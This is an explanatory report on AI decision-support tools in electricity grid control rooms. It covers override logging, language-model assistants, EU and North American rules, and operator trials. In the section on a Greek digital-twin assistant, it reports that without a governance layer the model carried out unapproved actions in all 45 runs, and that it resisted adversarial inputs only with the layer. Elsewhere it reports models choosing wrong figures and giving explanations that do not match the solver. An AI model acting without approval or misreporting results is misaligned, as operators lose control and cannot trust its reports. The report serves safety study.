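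The direct cost of energy skips is small relative to the attention they get. NESO has put it at £2.9 million a month, about 1% of the £302 million it spent on balancing in July 2026. But the lost income matters more to the owner of an idle battery than the national total does.

### Reason codes without a reason

NESO also publishes codes for why the control room passed over cheaper actions. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Event* (2023), a set of questions and answers, reports that only 0.4% of more than 575,000 instructions in 2022–23 had no code. But a computer program assigned the codes afterwards by a published method, without the engineers having stated their reasons.

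One participant objected that a small unexplained share doesn't prove the other codes are right. Another pointed out that the method labels any action taking less than five minutes as frequency control, which could hide skips between similar units. A third wanted a code for the limits of dispatching by hand. NESO promised to consider the comments when it reviewed the method. The objections are sound, because a program that must choose from a fixed list can fill nearly every field without finding the real cause.

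NESO described something closer to a true override record for its new optimiser, the Open Balancing Platform. Engineers could mark a unit as "restricted" so that the optimiser would leave it out and recompute, but they had to give a reason for the audit trail. They could also fall back on the old system. An investigator can learn far more from the engineer's recorded reason than from a code that a program chose later.

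### Manual dispatch in California

California ISO (CAISO) formally classifies instructions that operators issue outside its market software as "exceptional dispatches". CAISO's *Section 10 Market Manual Adjustment* says that these mainly deal with constraints that the software doesn't model. Others address local reliability, fires near transmission lines, or software failures. Operators log each instruction. Developers could use the frequent reasons in such a log to decide which constraint to add next.

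Operators can also change the software's inputs. In "load conformance", they raise or lower the demand forecast that the market software uses. CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026) reports that better processes have reduced the practice and lowered costs. CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) found that these adjustments were much larger in the five-minute dispatch than in the 15-minute market in most of the western areas it covers, but not in CAISO's own. One changed number can alter many instructions at once, so a log of the adjustment alone doesn't show which result the operator distrusted.

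### What an override record should hold

The British and Californian records suggest that a useful entry needs at least the following:

- Situation: the measurements and forecasts that the tool used, and how old they were.
- Advice: the recommendation, the alternatives, the evidence on the screen and the version of the software.
- Response: the form of override, its time, and the interaction mode in force.
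- Reason: what the operator knew or preferred, and whether it applies only tonight or permanently.
- Replacement: what the operator did instead, if anything.
- Result: what happened, along with a simulation of the rejected action under the conditions that actually followed.

Overrides that produce no action are easy to overlook. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Methodology* (2025), a report on a project to explain engineers' choices, defines a decision as the issuing of an instruction. Under that definition, considering a recommendation and choosing to wait is not a decision. A tool's developers would want to know when this happens, especially if waiting turned out to be right.

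The simulated result also guards against judging a rejection to be right just because nothing went wrong afterward. If an operator rejects a plan and the evening passes without incident, the plan might have worked just as well and cost less.

### Learning from overrides without copying habits

The simplest way to use override records is to fix the problems operators keep correcting. If operators reject a plan three times because a switch needs a crew on site, developers can add that constraint without training a model.

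Developers could also adjust the tool's preferences to match operators' choices, but this can go wrong. In the invented congestion example, the tool recommended B, with two switching actions, because w, its penalty for each action, was 3. Suppose the operator chooses A, which has one. A would have scored better than B only if w had been above 5, so a program that learns from this choice alone would raise w above 5.

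However, the operator actually rejected B because its second switch needed a crew and none was available that night. The next day the crew is back, but the tool now recommends A, which leaves eight points of overload instead of three. The tool learned something false from an accurate record of the choice. If the record had included the reason, developers could have treated the missing crew as a temporary limit and left w unchanged.

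Habits are harder to detect than missing crews. If engineers have long preferred familiar gas plants to batteries, a recommender trained to predict their choices will favor gas plants too. Operators will then agree with it more often, which may look like an improvement. NESO's summary of its transparency project on an innovation portal lists "convergence" between engineers and their support tools as an expected benefit. Convergence alone is a poor measure of success, because a tool can achieve it by copying engineers' mistakes.

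Comparing the results of the tool's advice and the operator's choice is a better test than counting how often the two agree. Developers could simulate both, have experienced operators review the cases where they differ most, and change the tool only where the operator's choice did better or the operator's reason proves sound. They can gather some of these cases before launch. National Grid ESO's *Dispatch Transparency Event Q&A*, published under NESO's former name, describes plans to run new dispatch tools in "shadow" mode to compare them with existing ones. If operators don't see the new tool's advice, it can't influence their choices, which makes the comparison cleaner.

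Operators can also learn from the records. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe "mirroring", in which the AI shows people patterns in their own decisions so that they can notice biases. For instance, an operator might learn that they reject most plans involving one substation, and then decide whether that still makes sense.

### Do demands for reasons discourage good overrides?

An operator who can accept a recommendation with one click but must justify every refusal has an incentive to accept. The effect would be strongest under time pressure, when a bad recommendation may also do the most harm. Being asked for reasons can also feel like an accusation, particularly where managers have a target to meet. NESO gives its engineers a tool that shows when skips occur and trains them to avoid skips. This may reduce careless skips, but it might also make an engineer hesitate to skip a battery for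 a good reason.

The volume of decisions is another obstacle. Dyke counts more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, or about 280 an hour. NESO's transparency project concluded that asking engineers about their decisions would be impractical and expensive. It planned instead to train models to predict their instructions and examine which factors most influence the predictions. This shows patterns across thousands of decisions but, as with any surrogate model, may not show the engineers' real reasons.

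These are good arguments against making operators explain an override as they make it, but not against recording reasons at all. The override should take effect immediately, and the system can automatically save the time, the grid state and the advice. The operator can add a reason later, by voice or from a short list that includes "not sure". After hearing from control room staff, NESO's project similarly planned to provide its analysis at the end of a shift or later instead of close to real time.

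Grid companies could also ask operators to explain only a sample of their decisions, including some acceptances. This would remove part of the incentive to agree and provide evidence of over-reliance that a log of refusals can't. Operators should answer more honestly if their answers are kept out of individual performance reviews, although investigators would still need access after a serious incident. It is unclear how much these measures would change operators' willingness to override. A simulator study could test this by giving the same wrong recommendations to crews with and without a compulsory reason field.

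## What extra rules does a language-model assistant need?

A conventional tool usually gives the operator a specific plan to accept or override. A language-model assistant also describes the grid in prose, often after choosing which calculations to run. The operator therefore has to judge whether the assistant ran the right calculations and described the results correctly, as well as whether the plan is good.

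### Questions, studies and drafts

Besides answering questions, some assistants turn a request such as "check what happens if we lose this line" into a series of calls to simulation software, then summarise the results. Others draft actions. The model in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) proposes which lines to open when a utility cuts power to reduce wildfire risk. It writes the plan as a structured list so that ordinary grid software can check it before anyone carries it out.

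Language models can fail in ways that an optimiser doesn't. They produce likely text, so they can write a plausible voltage that no program calculated. They also choose the tools and settings, and if they choose the wrong ones, even a correct calculation won't answer the operator's question.

The explanation may not match the calculation either. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026) built a typical assistant and tested it on planning tasks with two language models. It often found the right answer on the easier tasks. But when the models added their own analysis, such as picking the cheapest solution, it didn't match the solver's numbers. Even when the solver ran correctly, the models picked the wrong figures or reasoned about them incorrectly.

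Language-model assistants also have the faithfulness problem, and their fluent English makes it harder to spot. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stories that rationalise a result afterwards from explanations that offer testable evidence. An operator can test "losing this line pushes that one to 118%" by rerunning the simulation, but there is no such test for "this plan is robust".

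According to Latitude Media, operators at California ISO tested the four parts of their outage-review assistant separately in July 2025 because such systems can make things up.

### Where a person checks the output

*eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early design from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a US government research centre. In its 11-step workflow, the operator asks a question while live grid data stream in. The model drafts suggestions, software simulates them on a digital twin (a software model of the real grid), and the operator sees only the viable ones. The operator can then add a complication, such as a failed communications link. The software simulates the options again and removes any that could cause serious disruption, and the operator makes the final choice.

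A person therefore checks the output twice, using simulated results each time. But the operator doesn't see the discarded options, so an error in the digital twin could eliminate a good one without anyone noticing. The researchers tested eGridGPT only on matching equipment names between two grid models, which it did in minutes instead of the weeks staff usually need. That test didn't measure the quality of its advice in an emergency.

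GridMind, Argonne's assistant, uses one agent to schedule generation at the lowest cost and another to run contingency analysis (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025). Each agent is a language model that plans steps and calls other software. GridMind takes its numbers from stored solver results. The user checks the finished answer, but the published design never requires a person to approve anything.

Two of the paper's examples show how much this leaves to the user. In one, the researchers asked six language models for the five most critical lines on the IEEE 118-bus network. Five models gave the same list and a maximum overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini listed one different line and reported 165%. All six used the same solver, so the difference probably came from the requests they sent it or how they interpreted its output. The researchers had no reference answer to check against, and an operator using only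 one model wouldn't see the discrepancy.

In the other example, GridMind reported 4,242 megawatts of demand but only 3,868 megawatts of generation. Generation must cover demand and losses, so at least one of these totals was wrong or mislabelled. The assistant pointed out the gap, suggested possible causes and advised the user to check them, but it still described the solution's convergence as good. Taking numbers from a solver prevents the model from inventing them, but doesn't guarantee that they are consistent with each other.

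In a paper from France's RTE, *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) propose a planning agent that splits a study into steps and shows them to the user. Other agents carry out the plan once the user approves it, and they ask again before starting a new round of work. Stepping in earlier lets an engineer catch a missing scenario before it affects the results.

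RTE's first working component gives language models access to its simulator through 34 tools. It can also export a study as a script that another engineer could rerun. Picault and Goubet have tried it on N-1 studies, including some on full-size RTE grids, but user studies are still to come.

Some evidence from programming suggests that people examine plans more closely than single steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding assistant rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for permission to take individual actions. Plans also contain more to disagree with, so closer reading may explain only part of the difference.

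### Rules that the model can't bypass

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, don't rely on the model to follow instructions. Their assistant works with a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid, which has 35 connection points and 46 lines and uses stored measurements. A layer of conventional software stands between the language model and the twin, and handles each request as follows:

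1. The model reads the operator's request and replies in a fixed format, with either a request to use a tool or a final answer.
2. The layer checks that the tool is one of nine approved ones and that the settings are valid. It rejects an impossible date, for example.
3. If the tool has side effects, the layer pauses and asks the operator for approval.
4. The tool runs, and the layer reduces the results to a short list of labelled facts.
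5. The model requests another tool or writes an answer. By default, it has five steps.
6. The layer checks the answer, fills in the numbers and logs the whole exchange.

The model never writes the numbers itself. Suppose a simulation finds a line at 118% of its limit. The layer labels this fact F1 and stores it with its unit, time and source. The model writes "the highest loading is F1", and the layer replaces the label with the value. If the model types "118%" itself, the layer withholds the answer and displays a standard summary instead, even though the figure is right. *Grid-Mind* (2026), an assistant unrelated to Argonne's GridMind, has a looser safeguard that checks the numbers after the model writes its response.

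Each answer ends with a list of the facts used, along with the tool and settings that produced them. The model writes the rest in its own words, and the number rule would not stop it from writing "the line is comfortably within its limit at F1", which the operator would read as "the line is comfortably within its limit at 118%".

### Single-use approvals

For an action with side effects, the layer creates an approval token, a code that permits one action once. The token is valid only for one user, session, tool and exact set of settings, and by default it expires after five minutes. If an operator approves a simulation of losing line 12 at 18:00, the model can't use that approval for line 13 or to run the same simulation twice. The operator approves through a separate prompt, so a remark such as "fine" in the chat can't be treated as permission.

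This is a strict form of consent, but the token doesn't depend on the state of the grid. That hardly matters when simulating a specified hour, though real switching would need a new safety check just before the action.

The study didn't involve real switching. Only three of the nine tools need approval. One simulates line outages, and the other two start forecasts. None opens a breaker or changes a power plant's output, so the experiment can show whether the layer enforces approval, but not whether it would be wise to let a model propose live switching this way.

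The log includes blocked requests and expired approvals as well as completed actions. Few companies seem to have a comparable log. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

### Results with and without the layer

The researchers wrote 118 tasks, which included looking up data, simulating power flows and coping with missing measurements. They ran the set five times with their main model, Mistral-Nemo 12B, making 590 runs. The model chose the right tool and settings in 96.5% of the 310 runs that tested this, and the assistant completed 93.7% of all tasks successfully.

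They also checked four rules against the log:

- Only approved tools run.
- No run exceeds its step limit.
- No action with side effects runs without approval.
- Every number in an answer comes from computed results or the request's validated settings.

All four rules held throughout, including when the researchers gave the model inputs designed to make it break them. In a separate study, four language models each attempted the tasks three times, for 1,416 runs in total. Their success rates ranged from 89.8% to 94.1%, but the rules held in every run to which they applied.

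A perfect record still leaves some uncertainty. If the layer complied with probability c in each run, the chance of 1,416 clean runs would be c to the power of 1,416. That chance is 5% when

c = 0.05^(1/1416) ≈ 0.998,

so the researchers give 99.8% as an approximate lower bound. The formula assumes independent runs, whereas these repeated the same tasks. The figure describes performance on this benchmark and can't predict how often the layer would fail in a working control room.

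To find out what the layer and the language model each contributed, the researchers removed them in turn. Each version went through the tasks three times:

| | Full system | Model without the layer | Layer with fixed rules instead of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unapproved action | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Answers with supported numbers | 100% | 39.2% | 100% |
| Correct tool selection | 96.8% | 95.2% | 77.4% |
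| Task success | 94.1% | 29.1% | 82.2% |

Without the layer, the model carried out the action in all 45 runs that required approval. It chose tools nearly as well as it did with the layer, so skill at choosing tools did not prevent unauthorised actions.

The other differences need more careful reading. Many tasks counted as successful only if the assistant produced a warning or an approval request that the layer generates, which partly explains the 29.1%. Removing the layer also removed several safeguards against unsupported numbers. With only the summaries and the final check turned off, 93.2% of answers still had supported numbers. The 39.2% figure is therefore evidence for the safeguards together, not for any one of them.

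The version without a language model also followed every rule, but it couldn't handle requests that needed several steps, and it misread some unfamiliar wording. A control room whose operators ask the same few questions every day might reasonably prefer it, because a fixed menu is easier to test than a language model.

Safety checks added only 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, while a typical answer took 1.9 seconds with one user and 6.9 seconds with eight.

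### Correct numbers, wrong question

In 11 of the 310 runs that tested tool selection, the model chose the wrong data or settings. It answered one question about the next day's total demand with the generation forecast, and another about wind power with solar figures. Every number was genuine, so these answers complied with the rule on numbers. The source appeared below the answer, but the operator would have had to read it and notice the mismatch.

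In three other failures, the task was to simulate the loss of two lines, but the model proposed simulating the loss of only one. The layer correctly held each proposal for approval. An operator who approved one without noticing the omission would have received an accurate simulation of losing one line, and might have concluded that the grid could survive losing both.

No operators took part in the study. A test program automatically approved the proposals in their place. That was enough to test the tokens, but it couldn't show whether a person would have spotted the missing line.

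### What approval leaves unproven

An approval token proves that someone with the right login agreed to an exact action. To understand the action, that person also has to know what it will do and whether it matches the original request, and a list of settings may not show either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found the same weakness in coding assistants, whose approval prompts often show a command but not its effect on the user's files.

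Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the contents of a prompt matter. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an office assistant, such as sending a file. Half of the proposals broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions, for 960 in total:

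| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 57.1% | 16 seconds |
| The exact settings as well | 43.3% | 67.9% | 23 seconds |
| The settings, the user's instructions and a full history | 32.5% | 76.7% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 81.7% | 33 seconds |

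Showing people the exact settings reduced unsafe approvals, but they still approved more than two in five unsafe actions. The benefit of organising the facts around the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the prompt organised this way than with the exact-settings prompt, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

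Approval is an even weaker safeguard when people face repeated prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to support replacing most such prompts with an automatic check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects. Grid operators are trained for their job and know the harm a mistake can do, so they may do much better, but that needs testing.

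These findings suggest some changes to the Greek design. The approval prompt could quote the operator's request directly above the proposed settings, so that an operator who asked for "lines 12 and 17" can see that the settings list only "line 12". For a real action, the prompt should also show the simulated effect on the grid. Approving every line-outage simulation seems a poor use of operators' attention, so the software could run these without asking, as long as they change nothing outside the simulation.

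In a simulated control room, Mylonas and colleagues plan to compare operators who use the assistant with operators who use only their normal displays. They intend to measure speed, errors, trust and whether operators notice answers drawn from the wrong source. Proposals that leave out a line would also be worth including, because the software can enforce approval of them every time and still give the operator the wrong study.

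## What do the law and grid rules require?

As of December 2026, neither EU law nor the North American reliability standards specify how an advisory AI tool must explain a recommendation or record an override, so most of these design choices are left to grid companies. Older grid rules still apply to a company whatever software it uses. The EU's AI Act will add detailed duties in December 2027, but only for tools that count as "high-risk".

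### When is a grid tool high-risk?

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as "safety components" in the management and operation of electricity supply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 to redefine the term. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or performance optimisation doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

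A developer therefore can't settle the question by describing a congestion tool as a way to save money on redispatch, because the possible effects of a wrong recommendation also matter.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), putting a person in charge of the final decision doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk category, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment, but under the draft, a tool that produces a specific recommendation goes beyond preparation.

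The draft nevertheless interprets "safety component" narrowly. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, a system qualifies only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and the organisation using it is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. A national transmission system operator is likely to be one. Tools that only inform, support or optimise do not qualify.

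The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page for companies, show how hard this line is to draw:

| Tool | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
| Warns the control room of a likely outage, so that the operator can switch loads | No |
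| Forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision | No |

The first two could describe the same software. The European Commission reasons that the outage-warning tool is one precaution among several, doesn't act by itself, and doesn't cause an outage if its warning is false. This reasoning covers false alarms, but not missed warnings or harmful recommendations. It also relies partly on the person's role, which doesn't fit well with the draft guidelines.

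None of the electricity examples is a tool that recommends remedial actions. By the draft's reasoning, a day-ahead tool like GridOptions is probably outside the category, because operators have time to check its strategies and separate safety systems remain in place. A tool that recommends cutting load at HOLSTO to prevent a voltage collapse is much more likely to fall inside it, even if an operator has to approve the cut. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), which sets out the general principles, states that the guidelines can't settle such cases, because they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

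### Duties for a high-risk tool

The Act divides the duties between the "provider", which develops the system, and the "deployer", which uses it. A grid company that builds its own tool is both. The main duties for a control room are in Articles 12 to 14 and 26:

- Information: the provider's instructions must cover the tool's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limitations, and help users interpret its output. Where the tool can supply information that explains its output, the instructions must describe that too, but the Act doesn't prescribe an explanation technique.
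- Human oversight: the provider must design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely.
- Logging: the tool must record relevant events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
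- Staff: the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

The instructions for a tool that searches with the DC model would have to warn that the search can't detect voltage problems. A tool that carries out switching would need built-in safe stopping points to meet the duty to allow a safe stop.

Some of the duties leave a lot of room for interpretation. The oversight measures must be "appropriate and proportionate", but the Act sets no minimum time for an operator to check a recommendation. The logging rules also don't require a record of why an operator overrode a recommendation, so a company's log could comply without including the information its developers need most.

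The deployer must also follow the instructions, monitor the tool and suspend its use if it presents a risk. If the tool is linked to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must report the disruption to the authorities within two days. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions excludes critical infrastructure, so it doesn't entitle customers who lose power to an explanation.

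A grid company that adapts a general-purpose language-model assistant to give safety-critical advice can itself become the provider of a high-risk system. Under the European Union's amendment, the original supplier must then give the company technical documentation, information about known failure modes, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system.

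### What applies in December 2026?

The high-risk duties for electricity supply begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. Lawmakers postponed them partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new date is fixed, so further delays to standards won't move it.

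Tools already in use before that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they were already in use, but a state-owned grid company isn't necessarily a public authority. GridOptions could therefore remain exempt even if regulators decided that tools like it are high-risk. Adding a function that lets operators steer the search, as Koster proposes, might end the exemption.

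*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports criticism that this arrangement rewards companies for launching risky systems early. It could also discourage a grid company from improving an old tool. But making every existing system comply at once would be expensive, and could push companies to withdraw tools that operators have learned to use well.

The AI Act already requires companies to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whatever the risk level of the advisory tool. These measures must take account of the staff's training and the setting in which they use the tool. Until July 2026, companies had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The European Union's amendment states that they don't have to guarantee any particular level for an individual.

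The EU's regulation on system operation is more demanding about control room staff. It requires transmission system operators to train and certify the people who run the grid in real time, and nobody may work unsupervised in the control room without this certification. The training must cover the systems staff use on the job, so a company that introduces an AI tool already has a reason to train them on it.

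### North American standards

In the United States, NERC's reliability standards become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. The standards that matter most here apply with or without AI:

- Authority: TOP-001 requires a transmission system operator to maintain reliability through its own actions or by issuing "operating instructions". Power plants and others must obey these instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements.
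- Certification: PER-003 requires companies to staff real-time positions with people who hold a valid NERC certificate.
- Training: PER-005 requires companies to identify the tasks that affect reliability, train operators for them and verify that they can do them. When a task is added or changes, the company has six months to verify this again.
- Assessment: if the half-hourly real-time assessment finds that a limit has been exceeded, TOP-001 requires the company to start its plan to resolve the problem.
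- Data and alarms: TOP-010 requires procedures for dealing with poor-quality data, and a monitor that tells operators when their alarm software has failed.

The last requirement addresses the kind of alarm failure that FirstEnergy had in 2003. It covers alarm software, and a company that relies on an AI tool to alert operators would be wise to monitor that tool the same way.

NERC also defines an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel, which excludes a discussion of possible options. A recommendation on a screen therefore has no authority over a power plant until an operator turns it into an instruction. This doesn't prohibit automation, since protective relays already disconnect faulty lines without an operator's command.

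NERC's cybersecurity standards may also apply to the tool. They cover equipment whose loss, failure or misuse would harm reliable grid operation within 15 minutes. A tool that operators depend on in an emergency could meet that definition, but a planning tool may not.

NERC's white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations* (2024) treats AI as support for operators and discusses risks such as poor data and over-reliance. Companies can use it when they write their own procedures, but a white paper creates no enforceable duty.

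### Guidance on people and fallback

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies in the US and Australia, with partners in several other countries, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This guidance is also voluntary, but it gives more specific advice for operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

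The agencies advise companies to keep people responsible for safety decisions and not leave them to language models. They also warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills to work without it. Their recommendations include training, human oversight, and fail-safes that prevent an AI failure from disrupting the physical process.

Operators should therefore be able to switch off a congestion tool and still run contingency analysis, find a remedial action and carry it out. The company can test this by removing the tool halfway through a simulated emergency. This would reveal more than a written fallback procedure, which may rely on skills that operators no longer practise.

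### A wrong recommendation

Suppose an advisory tool recommends splitting a substation to relieve a line, but its simulation is wrong because it used an old breaker position. The operator accepts the recommendation. Ten minutes later another line trips, the new layout overloads a third line, and a town loses power.

The main duties would fall as follows:

| | EU, December 2026 | EU, if a high-risk tool goes into service after 2 December 2027 | United States |
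|---|---|---|---|
| Software provider | Contract and general liability law | Also: test the tool, disclose its limits, design it for oversight and logging | Contract and general liability law |
| Grid company | Keep the grid secure, run contingency analysis, train and certify operators, support AI literacy | Also: follow the instructions, support competent overseers, monitor the tool, keep logs | Maintain reliability, assess the grid, manage data quality, use certified operators |
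| Operator | Follow the employer's procedures and national law | No separate duty under the Act as the person overseeing the tool | Maintain certification and follow the employer's procedures |

The grid company can't transfer its duty to keep the grid secure to the software. How much responsibility the provider and the operator share depends on why the recommendation was wrong and why nobody caught it. If the provider knew that the tool sometimes used old breaker positions and left this out of the instructions, it would have breached its duty to provide information under the high-risk rules. If the instructions required a fresh simulation before switching but the company gave operators no time to run one, the company would be mainly responsible. An operator who had the time, saw a clear warning and ignored a required check would be harder to defend.

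An employer may still discipline an operator for ignoring a procedure, and NERC's certification programme allows action against an individual for gross or repeated negligence. But both the AI Act and the reliability standards place their main duties on organisations. Following one plausible recommendation doesn't make the operator responsible for the whole chain of failures.

The EU's new product liability directive covers software, including AI, that goes on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A person injured because of a defective tool could claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence, but would still have to show the defect, the harm and the link between them. The directive doesn't cover a factory's lost production. National law governs many other claims, so the same blackout could have different legal consequences in Germany and the Netherlands.

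### Does oversight leave the operator with the blame?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that blame for an accident often falls on the person nearest the controls, even if that person had little control over the automated system. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology's reputation. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) adds that people are often unable to provide the oversight that policies expect. Requiring a person's approval can then make a flawed system look safe and shift responsibility away from the institutions that chose it.

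A control room operator may have a working override button but too little time to work out whether to use it. For example, the operator may have five minutes to prevent a voltage collapse when the necessary check takes eight. Afterwards, the log will show that the tool recommended an action and the operator approved it, but it may not show that the check takes longer than the operator had.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it requires more than a stop button. The provider must make effective oversight possible, and the deployer must assign that oversight to competent people who have training, authority and support. If a company gives an operator an impossible task, the Act offers grounds for holding the company responsible. Removing the operator's power to intervene wouldn't help, since operators sometimes have information the software lacks.

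This reply is reasonable for high-risk tools, though it depends on regulators treating time as part of the "support" an overseer needs. It is much weaker for advisory tools outside the high-risk category, where the operator makes the final decision but the Act's oversight duties don't apply. Green proposes requiring institutions to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. A grid company could do this voluntarily by giving operators wrong recommendations in a simulator, measuring how long they need to detect them, and restricting the tool to situations that allow that much time.

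## What happened when grid operators tried these tools?

The main published evidence comes from two small studies. In 2022, the US laboratory PNNL reported testing its recommender, ACAT, with one engineer in its replica control room. The engineer distrusted ACAT and often ignored it. In 2025, TenneT reported testing GridOptions with the eight senior operators who use it, and they found it easy to use. Neither study measured how often people accept a wrong recommendation or reject a right one.

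### One engineer, seven scenarios

PNNL's participant was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and had real-time control room experience. Working operators were very hard to recruit because of the pandemic and the demands of running the grid, according to *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022).

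The longer account of the pilot, *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, describes three part-day sessions. After training, the engineer worked through seven scenarios on the IEEE 118-bus network: three easy, three medium and one hard. In one easy scenario, the loss of a 345-kilovolt line forced power onto long 138-kilovolt lines and overloaded some of them. In the hard one, the grid may have been one failure away from a blackout, and the contingency analysis software couldn't find a solution.

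The engineer faced each scenario both with and without ACAT, on different days. Each trial took about ten minutes. One console was for testing solutions in a simulator, and a second represented the real grid. A paper operations manual was always available. ACAT's recommendation appeared as text on a large monitor, and the engineer was free to ignore it.

### Speed and workload

On average, the engineer was slightly slower with ACAT, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The engineer also got faster with practice during the experiment, which made the comparison harder to interpret. The engineer was slower with ACAT in one medium scenario despite having solved the same problem before, but faster with it in another despite seeing the problem for the first time.

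The researchers measured workload in two ways. A chest harness recorded heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, which falls as mental effort rises. After each trial, the engineer filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about demands, effort and frustration.

The heart data suggested a higher workload with ACAT in three of the seven scenarios and, on some measures, in a fourth. They suggested a lower workload in one scenario and were mixed in another. The seventh produced too little data because the engineer remembered the solution and finished quickly. The questionnaire showed hardly any difference overall. Its largest difference was in a medium scenario about a lost transformer, where the engineer rated the work as more demanding with ACAT, although this was the only scenario in which the heart data suggested a lower workload with it.

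### Were the solutions better?

PNNL scored solutions with two penalties. The action penalty measured how much the engineer changed on the grid, for example by switching equipment or altering generators' output. The system penalty added up how far the grid still exceeded its limits afterwards.

The action penalty was higher with ACAT in four scenarios, lower in two and about the same in one. That is weak evidence against the tool, since a fair coin tossed six times lands heads at least four times in about a third of cases.

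The engineer's trust in ACAT was low in both scenarios with lower action penalties. In one, the lost transformer, the engineer had already solved the problem without ACAT, so practice may explain the improvement. In the other, the easy scenario with the lost 345-kilovolt line, the engineer used ACAT first, so practice would have favoured the trial without it. This second result is the pilot's best evidence that ACAT could improve a decision, but it comes from a single pair of trials.

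Another apparent success did not come from the tool. In a high-voltage scenario, the system penalty fell from 112.69 in the first run, without ACAT, to 8.41 in the last run, with it. But the engineer had already found the better solution in a run between the two, also without ACAT, and repeated it in the last run.

In a third case, with ACAT available, the engineer found a plan that removed every violation in the simulator. When carrying it out on the other console, the engineer skipped one step, switching a reactor, believing the rest would be enough. It wasn't, and the system penalty rose from zero to 78.99. The engineer still gave their own performance the highest possible rating, as in every other scenario. A control room could guard against this with software that compares the operator's actions with the plan they last simulated.

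### Why the engineer distrusted ACAT

After each trial, the engineer rated their trust in either ACAT or the written procedures on a five-point questionnaire. It covers what the researchers call cognitive trust (understanding, technical competence and reliability) and emotional trust (faith and personal attachment). In five of the seven scenarios, average trust ranged from 1.73 to 2.29 for ACAT and from 3.00 to 3.33 for the procedures.

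In the first scenario, the engineer's ratings of cognitive trust were about as high for ACAT as for the procedures. By the second, the ratings for ACAT had dropped well below those for the procedures, and they soon settled at a low level. Emotional trust started very low and rose a little.

The engineer gave several reasons in the interviews:

- ACAT identified locations by bus number, the label of a connection point in the computer model. Operators know substations by name, so they would have to translate each step before acting on it.
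- It recommended load shedding too often and increases in generation too rarely.
- It never suggested switching lines or starting power plants that were offline, both of which are common remedies.
- Its load-shedding steps lacked information that an operator would need, such as reactive power output.

The engineer said that, overall, interpreting ACAT's results took longer than solving the problem without them. An operator with a five-minute deadline would have good reason to ignore such a tool.

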